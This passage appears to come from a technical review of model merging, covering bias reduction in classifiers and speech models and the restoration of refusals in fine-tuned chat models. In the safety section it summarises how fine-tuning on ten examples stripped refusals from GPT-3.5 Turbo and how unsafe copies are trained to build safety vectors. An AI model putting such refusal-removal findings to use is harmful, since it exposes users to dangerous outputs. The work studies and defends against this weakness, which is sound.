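Here the loss grows gradually with the number of models, but it is incomplete. A copy scored about 1.5 on articles it had never seen, so even the average of four copies retained a clear trace of articles that only one of them had learned. The planted shortcuts seemed to disappear completely, but that may be because a classifier only chooses between two labels, so a trace too weak to change the label would go unnoticed.

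### Tweet classifiers biased by age and gender

Planted words are a poor substitute for social bias, so Zaman and colleagues next fine-tuned two copies of BERT on tweets whose authors' age and gender were known. For the age-biased classifier, they selected training data in which young people had written 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, with equal numbers of men and women. For the gender-biased classifier, they used the same percentages for men and balanced the ages instead.

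They compared averaging with INLP and with a classifier trained on both datasets together. The table gives the demographic parity difference and the true-positive-rate gap, and lower is better for both.

| Classifier | Parity difference | True-positive-rate gap | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Age bias* | | | |
| Age-biased original | 0.185 | 0.088 | 87.7% |
| INLP | 0.076 | 0.041 | 79.7% |
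| Combined data | 0.099 | 0.045 | 89.4% |
| Merged | 0.063 | 0.028 | 87.1% |
| *Gender bias* | | | |
| Gender-biased original | 0.122 | 0.081 | 87.2% |
| INLP | 0.071 | 0.055 | 87.1% |
| Combined data | 0.033 | 0.038 | 89.4% |
| Merged | 0.047 | 0.043 | 86.7% |

Merging reduced the parity difference by 66% for age and 61% for gender, and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. It reduced bias more than INLP did on every measure. LEACE, a newer method of the same kind as INLP, hardly reduced gender bias and made age bias slightly worse.

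Compared with merging, training on the combined data did better on gender bias and worse on age bias, and it was more than two points more accurate in both cases. It helps here, though it didn't with the planted words, because combining these datasets weakens the misleading pattern. Men wrote 80% of the positive tweets in one dataset and half in the other, so they wrote 65% of the combined positive tweets if the two sets are the same size. The rules about planted words stay the same however much other data one adds. Zaman and colleagues therefore recommend combined training when pooling the data changes the correlations, and merging when it doesn't. For people who have only the models and not their data, merging may be the only choice.

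These reductions probably overstate the benefit of merging somewhat, because Zaman and colleagues chose each merge weight to minimise the bias being measured. They gave the age-biased classifier a weight of 0.3 to reduce age bias and 0.4 to reduce gender bias, so the two "merged" rows in the table are different models, and neither achieved both 0.063 and 0.047. They count it as an advantage that merging needs no information about authors during training, but choosing the merge weight this way does need that information.

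The merge weight for gender is also a little puzzling, because it gave the gender-biased classifier 0.6 of the merge. If averaging only diluted bias, gender bias would be lowest with that classifier left out. The age-biased classifier may have had a slight gender bias in the opposite direction, so that the two partly cancelled. The measure wouldn't reveal this because it takes absolute values. But the researchers also wanted a merge weight that suited both measures of bias, and that alone might explain the choice.

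Merging also brings in some of the other model's bias, as Zaman and colleagues acknowledge. The age-biased classifier becomes less biased on age but acquires some gender bias. That may be a good trade, but it could be a bad one for people affected by both biases, such as older women. Neither bias measure would show this, because one covers only age and the other only gender.

### When the experts share a bias

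Zaman and colleagues say that their method only works when the models don't share the unwanted feature. This severely restricts its use on language models, because experts with a common base all inherit that base's stereotypes. The merge includes the base weights in full, so averaging removes only biases that fine-tuning added. In their tweet experiment, they knew that the two biases differed because they had created them. With public models, someone would have to test each expert for each bias before merging.

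A shared bias may even grow if one adds task vectors instead of averaging them. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Knowledge Hurts*, found that addition counts shared changes several times over. They split the merged change in each layer into separate directions and calculated how strongly each expert's own contribution appears in the result:

sᵢ = 1 + Σ ⟨aⱼ, aᵢ⟩ / ‖aᵢ‖²

Here aᵢ is expert i's contribution in a given direction, the sum runs over all the other experts j, and ⟨aⱼ, aᵢ⟩ is large when experts i and j make similar contributions. If no other expert contributes anything similar, sᵢ is 1 and expert i's change is merged at its original size. If three experts make exactly the same change, sᵢ is 3.

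Li and colleagues found most of this excess in a few dominant directions. Scaling those directions back improved the performance of plain addition by 13.0%. They measured accuracy, not social bias, but the formula applies to any weight change. If three experts had learned a stereotype through the same weight change, adding their task vectors would triple that change. The merged model wouldn't necessarily behave three times as badly, but it would be wise to test again for shared biases after merging.

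### One expert for each social group

Fairness might also improve if each group had its own expert. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) divided their training data by gender or race, fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group's examples, and added up the task vectors, each multiplied by the same merge weight λ between 0 and 1. They compared the merged model with two models trained on all the groups' data together, one by full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and one with a LoRA adapter.

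Using the same merge weight for every group may not give them equal influence on the merged model. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that a task vector's length grows almost in proportion to the amount of training data. Their hate speech dataset has 2,057 texts labelled "women" but only 114 labelled "non-binary", so the women's task vector could dominate.

They trained LLaMA-2 7B to detect hate speech, and the smaller models DistilBERT and Qwen2.5-0.5B to detect toxic comments. Their parity difference is the gap in how often the classifier flags texts about different groups. It counts only the "flagged" label, so with two labels it is half the size of Zaman and colleagues' measure. They also report the equalised odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. The table shows the worst result for any group. Ranges are 95% confidence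 intervals, and the merged DistilBERT models have only single estimates.

| Model and groups | Method | Accuracy | Parity difference | Equalised odds difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT, gender | Full fine-tuning | 94.6–94.8% | 0.089–0.110 | 0.616–0.643 |
| | Merged | 94.0% | 0.045 | 0.336 |
| DistilBERT, race | Full fine-tuning | 94.7% | 0.099–0.100 | 0.257–0.354 |
| | Merged | 93.6% | 0.058 | 0.129 |
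| Qwen2.5-0.5B, gender | Full fine-tuning | 88.4–88.6% | 0.093–0.119 | 0.060–0.084 |
| | Merged | 81.0–82.0% | 0.100–0.103 | 0.130–0.143 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, gender | Full fine-tuning | 79.1–84.9% | 0.062–0.113 | 0–0.179 |
| | Merged | 80.3–88.2% | 0.026–0.094 | 0–0.086 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, race | Full fine-tuning | 79.0–90.4% | 0–0.035 | 0–0.073 |
| | Merged | 79.7–87.2% | 0–0.027 | 0–0.131 |

DistilBERT improved a great deal while losing about one percentage point of accuracy. Qwen became less accurate without becoming fairer, although it still did better than with LoRA. For LLaMA-2, the intervals overlap too much to support a conclusion. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues found that merging was fairer than full fine-tuning for five of seven gender groups but only three of eight racial groups.

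Even the DistilBERT result may only reflect a classifier that flags fewer comments overall. Such a classifier tends to have smaller gaps between groups because all its rates are closer to zero, and its accuracy would hardly suffer if toxic comments are rare. Comparing the overall rates at which the two classifiers flag comments would help to settle this.

Another experiment used a vision model that judges whether a face is older than 30. Merging lowered its parity difference between racial groups from 0.34–0.39 to 0.24–0.29, but accuracy fell from about 85% to 73%. Few people would accept that loss, since the model performs worse on average for every group.

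The merge weight λ had a large effect. For LLaMA-2, accuracy averaged over the groups was highest at λ = 0.2, but disparities were also high there. Above 0.3, disparities fell while accuracy remained competitive. Tuning λ for accuracy alone could therefore produce one of the less fair models.

### Adding the vector of a badly served group

Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues also tried a more targeted correction. They identified the groups for which the fully fine-tuned LLaMA-2 was least fair, which were men and women for gender, and Asian and Native American for race. They then added one such group's task vector to the model in increasing amounts.

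The results depended on which group's vector was added. Adding the vector for men steadily reduced the average disparities and slightly raised accuracy, but accuracy for women remained lower and their fairness scores did not consistently improve. Adding the vector for women made the classifier more accurate for trans women but less fair to men. Adding the Asian vector reduced the average disparities, while adding the Native American vector increased them and left accuracy about the same.

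The Native American expert may have had too little training data, as the dataset has only 153 texts for that group. If so, the method is least reliable for the small groups that most need it. Either way, a group's own vector may not help that group and may harm others, so one has to check every group after each addition.

### The proposed bound on disparity

Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem. If λ_g is the merge weight for group g and Δθ_g is that group's task vector, then

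parity difference ≤ 2L Σ |λ_g − 1| ‖Δθ_g‖

where L limits how fast the classifier's scores can change as its weights change. A similar bound for the equalised odds difference starts from the value for a "balanced" model and adds a term that grows with the square root of the expression above. As every λ_g approaches 1, the bound on the parity difference shrinks to zero. They argue that this explains why disparities fell as they raised the merge weight.

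The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that the balanced model has no parity difference at all. Given a perfectly fair model, it follows almost immediately that models with similar weights are nearly fair. The assumption is justified by a second one, that the groups' data are alike except for the group label. This is rarely true of real data, since some groups attract more hate speech than others.

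The proof also seems to contain a mistake. It defines the balanced model as the base plus the average of the task vectors, which corresponds to λ_g = 1/G for G groups, but a few lines later it treats the balanced model as if every λ_g were 1. With the definition as written, the bound should contain |λ_g − 1/G| instead. For seven gender groups, the bound would reach zero at a merge weight of about 0.14 and rise after that, whereas the measured disparities were falling at merge weights above 0.3. Redefining the balanced model as the base plus the full sum of the task vectors could repair the proof, but would require assuming that this model is fair.

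Even a correct bound of this kind only limits how large the disparity can be, so the disparity doesn't necessarily fall when the bound does. The theorem also requires the merge weights to add up to the number of groups. If every group has the same merge weight, that weight must be 1, which excludes nearly all the merges tested, though the proof doesn't appear to use this condition. The role of ‖Δθ_g‖ is still useful, because a group with a long task vector can shift the merged model's behaviour more, so its merge weight deserves more care.

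### Speech recognition for eighteen groups

The most recent test of merging one expert per group comes from speech recognition. In *InterCorrect*, Bravo-Bravo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided speakers into eighteen overlapping groups by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic background and first language. Their system uses a connector to join a speech model, Whisper-large-v3, to a small language model, TinyLlama 1.1B. They fine-tuned a copy of the connector for each group and merged only the connectors.

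Before merging, the system had a word error rate of 7.38%, or roughly seven errors for every hundred words spoken. Five merging methods lowered it to between 6.38% and 6.77%. The average error also fell within each of the five categories. Some of this gain may not be due to merging, because the experts had trained further on data the base system had already seen. A base system with the same amount of extra training would have been a useful comparison.

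Bravo-Bravo and colleagues then tried to help speakers who belong to two badly served groups. For selected pairs of groups, they merged the two experts, trained the result further on speakers who belong to both, and added the change from this training to the full merge. The best version, which used TIES and chose pairs from the groups with the most errors, reduced the error rate to 5.13%. Corrections for randomly chosen pairs gave 6.48%, slightly worse than TIES without correction, so the choice of pairs mattered.

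The version with the fewest errors had an average error of 4.71% across age groups, down from 7.07% for the base system. But the gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups widened, as did the gap for socioeconomic background. Developers might still prefer this version if they care more about the quality of service than about equal service, but they wouldn't see that tradeoff from average error alone.

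### Comparing merging algorithms

The survey of thirteen models by Shirafuji and colleagues is the broadest comparison of merging algorithms for social bias. They merged each model with its bias-inverted copy because they considered it unrealistic to assume that an unbiased model is available. This is a form of subtraction, so the survey can't show whether averaging ordinary models makes their different biases fade, but it does show how the choice of algorithm affects the result.

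They compared seven algorithms. Besides linear merging, SLERP and TIES, these were:

- the Karcher mean, which extends the idea of a midpoint on a sphere to any number of models;
- NuSLERP, a variant of SLERP that rescales each layer separately;
- DELLA, which resembles DARE but is more likely to keep large changes;
- Nearswap, which blends two models more strongly where their weights are already similar.

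Three tests measured bias, and eight tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark measured ability. BBQ has about 58,000 questions about social groups, some of which lack the information needed for an answer, and measures how far a model's answers follow stereotypes. In BOLD, the model continues the beginnings of texts about different groups, and a classifier rates how favourable the continuations are. In HONEST, the model completes sentences about people of various identities, and the test counts the completions that contain offensive words. Of the three SuperGLUE tasks below, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, COPA requires the model to choose the more likely of two causes or effects, and ReCoRD requires it to fill in a missing name in a news story. The scores are averages over all the models, with a merge weight of 0.5 for the inverted copy.

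| Algorithm | BoolQ | COPA | ReCoRD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original models | 0.683 | 0.786 | 0.854 |
| Linear | 0.683 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| Nearswap | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.788 |
| SLERP | 0.656 | 0.660 | 0.755 |
| NuSLERP | 0.507 | 0.625 | 0.532 |
| DELLA | 0.565 | 0.573 | 0.272 |
| Karcher mean | 0.511 | 0.592 | 0.252 |
| TIES | 0.511 | 0.570 | 0.214 |

Linear merging preserved ability best but reduced bias less than SLERP and Nearswap, which lost about 5% on SuperGLUE on average. The other four algorithms were much more destructive, and Shirafuji and colleagues consider them unsuitable for reducing bias. They recommend SLERP with a merge weight of 0.2 to 0.3 as the best compromise. Their reasons are not entirely clear, because they say at one point that SLERP at these settings reduces bias less than linear merging, and in their conclusion that it reduces bias more.

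The poor results of the other four may reflect software settings as much as the algorithms. The Karcher mean of two models is a point on the arc between them, so it should give the same result as SLERP, but it scored 0.252 on ReCoRD while SLERP scored 0.755. The Karcher mean and TIES also each scored exactly the same at a merge weight of 0.1 as at 0.5 on all eight tasks, as if the merge weight had no effect. That could happen if the software rescaled the merge weights to add up to 1, because the merge had only one task vector, which TIES would then always apply at full strength. In a fair comparison, each algorithm would have to change the model by the same amount.

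LLaMA-2 7B was an exception. Its BBQ score stayed between about 0.233 and 0.235 with every algorithm and merge weight, and its SuperGLUE score hardly changed either. Shirafuji and colleagues attribute this to differences between LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3. A simpler explanation is that training on stereotyped sentences had barely changed the model, so its inverted copy was almost identical to the original. Otherwise it's hard to see how TIES could ruin most of the other models but barely affect this one.

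## Restoring the safety of a specialised model by merging

Developers often build a specialised model by fine-tuning a chat model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. This extra training can weaken the refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. Several teams have tried to restore them by merging the specialised model with a safer one, such as the original chat model or a copy trained to refuse. These methods can only transfer safety that one of the models already has, whereas averaging two models with different biases may weaken both biases even if neither model is unbiased.

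### How harmless training weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem on Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They deliberately removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on only ten examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers, also reduced both models' safety, but by less. The researchers suggest that a model may forget its safety training while it learns something else, or that training it to be useful may conflict with training it to be harmless.

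Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, measured how much fine-tuning on five harmless datasets damaged the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Three datasets taught the model to follow instructions in English, Chinese or Hindi, one taught it programming, and one was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe responses to 2.2% of the 550 questions in CatQA, a test the researchers had written. Afterwards, the average was 33.6% with LoRA adapters and 22.2% with full fine-tuning. Even training on the mathematics problems raised the rate to 31.1% with LoRA.

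These percentages include some answers that aren't dangerous. The CatQA questions cover everything that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, so some are about explosives and others are about minimising tax on retirement income. But the increase is large, and other teams found the same pattern with other tests.

### Averaging the models from before and after

The simplest repair comes from Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They average the chat model with its specialised version:

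merged weights = (1 − λ) × chat weights + λ × specialised weights

Merging a specialised model with the chat model it was fine-tuned from, by taking a weighted average of their weights, needs no safety data or further training. This is the same as adding λτ to the chat model, where τ is the specialised model's task vector, so the merge just scales down everything that fine-tuning changed.

Farn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four tasks, with three training runs for each. They then sent the models 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 330 from HEx-PHI, and used the WildGuard classifier to judge the responses. Each cell below gives the results for the chat model, the specialised model and the model made by averaging the two, in that order.

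| Task | Task score | Harmful-response rate, AdvBench | Harmful-response rate, HEx-PHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 0.61 → 0.68 → 0.69 | 0% → 4.3% → 0.6% | 1.2% → 14.8% → 6.4% |
| Medical assistance | 0.52 → 0.57 → 0.57 | 0% → 30.1% → 0.3% | 1.2% → 38.9% → 4.1% |
| Programming | 0.72 → 0.74 → 0.75 | 0% → 2.3% → 0.7% | 1.2% → 11.7% → 4.3% |
| Using software tools | 0.93 → 0.96 → 0.96 | 0% → 0.8% → 0.8% | 1.2% → 3.5% → 2.4% |

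The merged models kept the whole improvement on every task and lost between 45% and 92% of the added harm on HEx-PHI. If skill and harm had both grown in proportion to λ, keeping half of the change would have kept half of each. But the scores for medical assistance and tool use only measure how similar the answers are to reference answers, so they don't measure whether the medical advice was correct.

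Farn and colleagues chose the merge weight λ by task performance alone, so their safety results do not come from tuning λ for safety. For medical assistance, the best λ was around 0.5 to 0.6. Hammoud and colleagues instead use safety data to set their merge weights.

Other merging algorithms did worse than linear merging on the medical model. Its harmful-response rate on HEx-PHI was 24.3% with SLERP and 23.4% with DARE, compared with 4.1% with linear merging. The SLERP result is surprising because SLERP and linear merging should give nearly the same model when the two models being merged are this similar. Part of the gap may come from using a different λ for each algorithm, although Farn and colleagues report that harm also rose more slowly with λ under linear merging.

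In a revised version of their paper, Farn and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Averaging reduced harm at every size they compared, while dropout and weight decay, two standard regularisation methods, helped only slightly. Averaging also restored most of Llama 3's ability to follow detailed instructions, which had declined most after the reasoning and medical training. Merging therefore seems to restore a range of the chat model's abilities, including refusing harmful requests.

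### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to restore the refusals without scaling down the new skill. Their method, RESTA, assumes that fine-tuning moves a chat model in a useful direction and also some distance in an unsafe one. It therefore adds a "safety vector" to the specialised model:

repaired weights = specialised weights + γ × safety vector

To compute the safety vector, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained an unsafe copy of the chat model on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers, and subtracted the copy's weights from the chat model's. If they had subtracted the pretrained model's weights instead, the vector would also have included what the chat model learned about being helpful. Adding the safety vector is the same as subtracting the unsafe copy's task vector, so RESTA is a version of the subtraction method that others used against toxicity and stereotypes. It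 needs a small set of harmful data and one more training run, but the same vector then works for every specialised model of the same kind.

With γ = 0.5, the average share of unsafe responses on CatQA fell from 33.6% to 13.2% for the LoRA models and from 22.2% to 4.7% for the fully fine-tuned ones. First applying DARE to the specialised model's changes lowered these figures slightly further, to 12.2% and 4.3%. Merging barely reduced the models' specialised skills. On GSM8K, the LoRA model's score stayed at 26.4%, and the fully fine-tuned model's rose from 31.4% to 31.8%. The largest relative loss was in programming with LoRA, where the score fell from 15.9% to 14.6%, a difference of two of the test's 164 problems.

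The 100 harmful questions came from CatQA, so the safety vector was partly derived from the test questions. But it also worked on three other sets of harmful questions, where the overlap can't explain the improvement. On HarmfulQA, for example, the LoRA models' unsafe responses fell from 18.2% to 5.9%.

The repair was weaker in other languages. On a Chinese translation of CatQA, unsafe responses from the LoRA models fell from 55.1% to 37.8%, still far above the chat model's 15.3%. The chat model was about seven times as likely to respond unsafely in Chinese as in English, so there was less safety to restore.

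### Adding a chat model's changes to a domain expert

Many domain experts have no lost refusals to recover, because their developers trained them from a pretrained model that had never learned to refuse. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) introduced MergeAlign for such models. It takes the expert's task vector (the domain vector) and the task vector of a chat model trained from the same pretrained model (the alignment vector), and adds both:

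merged weights = pretrained weights + domain vector + alignment vector

MergeAlign's developers call this interpolation, but the main version uses both vectors at full strength. Lower merge weights gave worse results. The method needs no training or safety data, only a suitable chat model, which most families of open-weight models include.

The experiments used medicine and finance experts trained from Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the chat model. They compared merging with two kinds of preference training, which use pairs of better and worse responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, while limiting how far the trained model moves from a reference model. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines a similar comparison with ordinary fine-tuning and needs no reference model.

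The safety columns show the rates of safe responses to 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails and to 659 red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers. The task score averages five tests in the expert's field.

| Model | Task score | BeaverTails | Red-team prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Medicine* | | | |
| Domain expert | 61.4 | 67.8% | 29.7% |
| Chat model | 58.1 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
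| Expert after DPO | 59.5 | 68.5% | 39.6% |
| Expert after ORPO | 59.8 | 81.5% | 45.8% |
| SLERP merge | 62.2 | 95.5% | 92.3% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| *Finance* | | | |
| Domain expert | 74.5 | 79.7% | 53.0% |
| Chat model | 70.8 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Expert after DPO | 70.4 | 68.5% | 35.1% |
| Expert after ORPO | 74.1 | 83.7% | 49.6% |
| SLERP merge | 73.2 | 96.3% | 92.4% |
| MergeAlign | 74.1 | 99.7% | 97.9% |

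MergeAlign made both experts about as safe as the chat model, with almost no drop in average task score. DPO made the finance expert less safe.

This doesn't show that merging is better than preference training in general, because the DPO and ORPO models were trained with LoRA on only 7,000 examples, while the merge used all the safety training that Meta had given Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When MergeAlign's developers applied ORPO to all the medicine expert's weights, its BeaverTails score rose from 81.5% to 89.6%, but its task score fell to 58.6. A better preference dataset with LoRA gave a BeaverTails score of 86.1%. More effort might narrow the gap further, but if a well-trained chat model already exists, it seems wasteful to recreate its safety training on a small budget.

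A likely reason SLERP was less safe than MergeAlign is that it merged in less of the aligned model. The SLERP merge took its middle layers entirely from the domain expert, while MergeAlign adds the full alignment vector to every layer. MergeAlign's developers think SLERP was less safe because it interpolates all the parameters instead of only the task vectors. That can't be the main reason, because averaging two whole models amounts to averaging their task vectors, and SLERP comes close to this for similar models.

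Some losses also don't show in the average task scores. In finance, MergeAlign raised accuracy on judging the sentiment of financial phrases from 65.6% to 74.3%, but lowered it on ConvFinQA, a set of multi-step questions about financial reports, from 74.4% to 67.6%. The drop on ConvFinQA removed most of the benefit of specialising for that task.

They also tried the method on two other experts. It made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B safer with little effect on its programming, but made Qwen2.5-Math-7B less safe and worse at mathematics. They suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to weight changes. That may explain the lost skill, but it's less clear why adding the chat model's changes would also reduce safety.

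### Merging only the layers that have drifted

All the methods so far change every layer that fine-tuning changed, whether or not that layer had anything to do with the lost refusals. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, tried to be more selective. Their method works on LoRA adapters and has four steps:

1. Train a safety adapter for the chat model on harmful requests paired with safe responses.
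2. For each layer, subtract the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's. The difference V shows how that layer changed when the model learned to be a safe assistant.
3. Compute how closely the specialised adapter's change ΔW follows the directions in V. With C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, the measure is the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, replace ΔW with α × ΔW + (1 − α) × ΔW_safe, where ΔW_safe is the safety adapter's change to that layer. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

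The method used by Djuhera and colleagues needs the pretrained model, the chat model and some safety data. They trained safety adapters on 100 to 2,500 examples from a public collection and kept the safest one, which they could reuse for every task. Thresholds around 0.7 worked best, with the safety adapter supplying perhaps a fifth to a third of each merged layer. At these settings, the method merged 28 of the Llama-2 adapter's 64 layers.

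They fine-tuned four chat models on GSM8K and compared SafeMERGE with other methods of restoring safety. "Mixed data" means adding 2,500 safety examples to the task data during fine-tuning. For each model, the first row gives accuracy on GSM8K and the second gives the harmful-response rate on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Chat model | Specialised | Mixed data | RESTA | Averaging | SafeMERGE |
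| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B: GSM8K | 22.7% | 27.4% | 26.0% | 24.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Llama-2-7B: harmful | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K | 73.8% | 78.2% | 77.4% | 74.2% | 77.1% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: harmful | 11.3% | 28.3% | 12.5% | 11.9% | 13.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B: GSM8K | 58.4% | 70.1% | 72.7% | 60.7% | 69.3% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B: harmful | 18.2% | 25.3% | 13.7% | 18.8% | 17.4% | 8.2% |
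| Qwen-2.5-7B: GSM8K | 54.6% | 77.0% | 77.8% | 56.3% | 65.7% | 78.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B: harmful | 14.2% | 22.1% | 12.5% | 18.3% | 17.7% | 10.1% |

SafeMERGE kept nearly all the new skill, and on three of the four models it brought harm below the original chat model's level. Results were similar on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and on three telecommunications datasets. A second classifier's results closely matched those of the classifier that produced these harm scores.

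RESTA did much worse here than in the original experiments. On the last three models, it removed at least four fifths of the GSM8K gain from fine-tuning. Djuhera and colleagues didn't have the original harmful data and trained their unsafe copies on other datasets, which may have produced a safety vector that interfered more with mathematics. Their test of averaging may not be quite fair either, because the formula they give adds half of the chat model's weights to the full specialised model rather than taking the average that Farn and colleagues proposed.

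The settings also favour SafeMERGE somewhat, because Djuhera and colleagues tuned them on the test data, although they say they did the same for the rival methods. For Llama-3.1, they repeated the tuning on a fifth of the data, tested on the rest, and got about the same results.

It's less certain that the similarity measure identifies unsafe layers. A change that doesn't follow the directions in V might have nothing to do with safety. V also includes whatever the chat model learned about being helpful, which is why Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided using this difference. When Djuhera and colleagues instead chose layers by the size of their changes, the resulting Llama-3.1 model was far worse, with 42.1% on GSM8K and 17.4% harmful responses. But 42.1% is far below the chat model's 73.8%, so something besides a poor choice of layers may have gone wrong in that comparison.

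### Keeping safety and task weights apart

*LED-Merging* makes an even finer selection, weight by weight. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary merging harms safety because methods such as TIES judge a change by its size, which is a poor guide to whether it matters for safety, and because changes from different experts conflict in the same weights.

The method estimates how important each weight is to an expert's task by running example questions and answers through the model and multiplying each weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. It selects a weight for an expert only if the weight ranks high in both the base model and that expert. It then discards every weight selected for more than one expert and adds the remaining changes to the base. It requires no training, but it needs example data for each task and a search over how many weights to keep.

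The table shows merges of a chat model with a mathematics expert. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are sets of harmful requests, and the figures are harmful-response rates.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Llama-3-8B* | | | |
| Chat model | 21.5% | 18.7% | 81.1% |
| Mathematics expert | 42.0% | 50.6% | 79.0% |
| Linear merge | 26.5% | 28.9% | 54.6% |
| LED-Merging | 21.0% | 11.3% | 49.9% |
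| *Mistral-7B* | | | |
| Chat model | 54.8% | 53.1% | 50.2% |
| Mathematics expert | 46.0% | 69.6% | 75.4% |
| Linear merge | 55.8% | 69.6% | 60.9% |
| LED-Merging | 16.0% | 24.2% | 50.3% |

The merged models are much safer than the mathematics experts, but they lose much of the experts' mathematical ability. The merged Llama model solved only about half the GSM8K problems, while both of the models that went into it had solved about 80%. The merged Mistral model did no better on GSM8K than the chat model alone, so there was little point in including the expert. Ma and colleagues nevertheless say in their abstract that the method preserves 95% of task performance.

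An experiment on Mistral links the lost mathematical skill to the step that discards shared weights. When Ma and colleagues left out that step, the merged model scored 72.9% on GSM8K but complied with 63.0% of the HarmBench requests. They also found that the weights most important for safety and for mathematics overlap heavily in Llama 3, especially in the attention layers, which combine information from different words. If many weights serve both purposes, a method that separates the two has to lose some safety or some mathematical skill.

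LED-Merging did better with a programming expert. Merging the expert with the Llama 3 chat model lowered its HarmBench rate from 61.3% to 14.8% and raised its score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, from 33.6% to 47.2%. Its score on another programming test fell from 42.7% to 37.8%.

The merged Mistral model complied with only 16% of the HarmBench requests, which is puzzling because both original models complied with about half. Damage can make a model look safe, and Ma and colleagues left out the safety scores of several other merges for that reason. The merged Mistral model could still solve half of the mathematics problems, so it wasn't that badly damaged, but it would be worth reading its responses before trusting the 16% figure.

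### Bias and toxicity in Chichewa and Māori models

The tests above all count responses to harmful requests, which reveal little about stereotypes. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, provide some evidence on bias. They adapted Gemma 3 to Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and to Māori. For each language, they continued the pretraining of Gemma's pretrained version on text in that language and in English, and then fine-tuned it on instructions. They merged the resulting language expert with Gemma's chat version:

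merged weights = pretrained weights + 0.4 × chat task vector + 0.6 × language task vector

They chose these merge weights by performance in English and the new language, not by bias. The 4B merged model averaged 50.9 over twelve Chichewa tests, compared with 36.9 for Gemma's chat model.

The bias and toxicity tests were in English. Higher scores are better on BBQ and ToxiGen. RealToxicityPrompts has the model continue pieces of text and measures how toxic the continuations are, so lower scores are better.

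| Model | BBQ | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *4 billion parameters* | | | |
| Gemma 3 chat model | 59.3 | 81.5 | 0.35 |
| Chichewa, unmerged | 48.7 | 42.5 | 4.79 |
| Chichewa, merged | 54.3 | 77.6 | 1.44 |
| Māori, unmerged | 45.8 | 43.3 | 5.87 |
| Māori, merged | 55.4 | 79.5 | 1.53 |
| *12 billion parameters* | | | |
| Gemma 3 chat model | 67.4 | 86.2 | 0.21 |
| Chichewa, unmerged | 54.4 | 60.6 | 4.26 |
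| Chichewa, merged | 70.6 | 86.5 | 0.85 |
| Māori, unmerged | 58.2 | 60.1 | 4.36 |
| Māori, merged | 69.3 | 86.5 | 0.85 |

The merged models are much closer to Gemma than the unmerged ones, and the larger ones slightly exceed it on BBQ and ToxiGen. On RealToxicityPrompts, they are still about four times as toxic as Gemma, though Gemma's toxicity is very low.

Some of the improvement may reflect general ability. The BBQ score here appears to be the share of correct answers, which rises when a model's reading comprehension improves as well as when it relies less on stereotypes. The common version of ToxiGen, which Zamir and colleagues may have used, tests whether a model recognises toxic statements, not whether it writes them. RealToxicityPrompts is the most direct of the three tests, and the merged models fall furthest short of Gemma on it.

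The bigger gap in the evidence is the language of the tests. People will use these models in Chichewa and Māori, and the RESTA experiments showed that a model can be much less safe in another language than in English. Zamir and colleagues acknowledge that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages. They call for new safety data that reflect local norms, and for language-specific guard models.

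### Does merging just undo the specialisation?

Plain averaging makes a specialised model safer only by moving it back towards its safer starting point, since the formula just scales down the task vector. This matters less if the model keeps its new skill, as it did in all four of Farn and colleagues' tasks. But fine-tuning had improved those scores by only 0.02 to 0.07, so there was little skill to lose. When Djuhera and colleagues tested averaging on Qwen-2.5, fine-tuning had added 22 percentage points on GSM8K, and the merge kept only about half of them. Averaging may therefore be a poor choice when a model has learned a lot from its specialisation.

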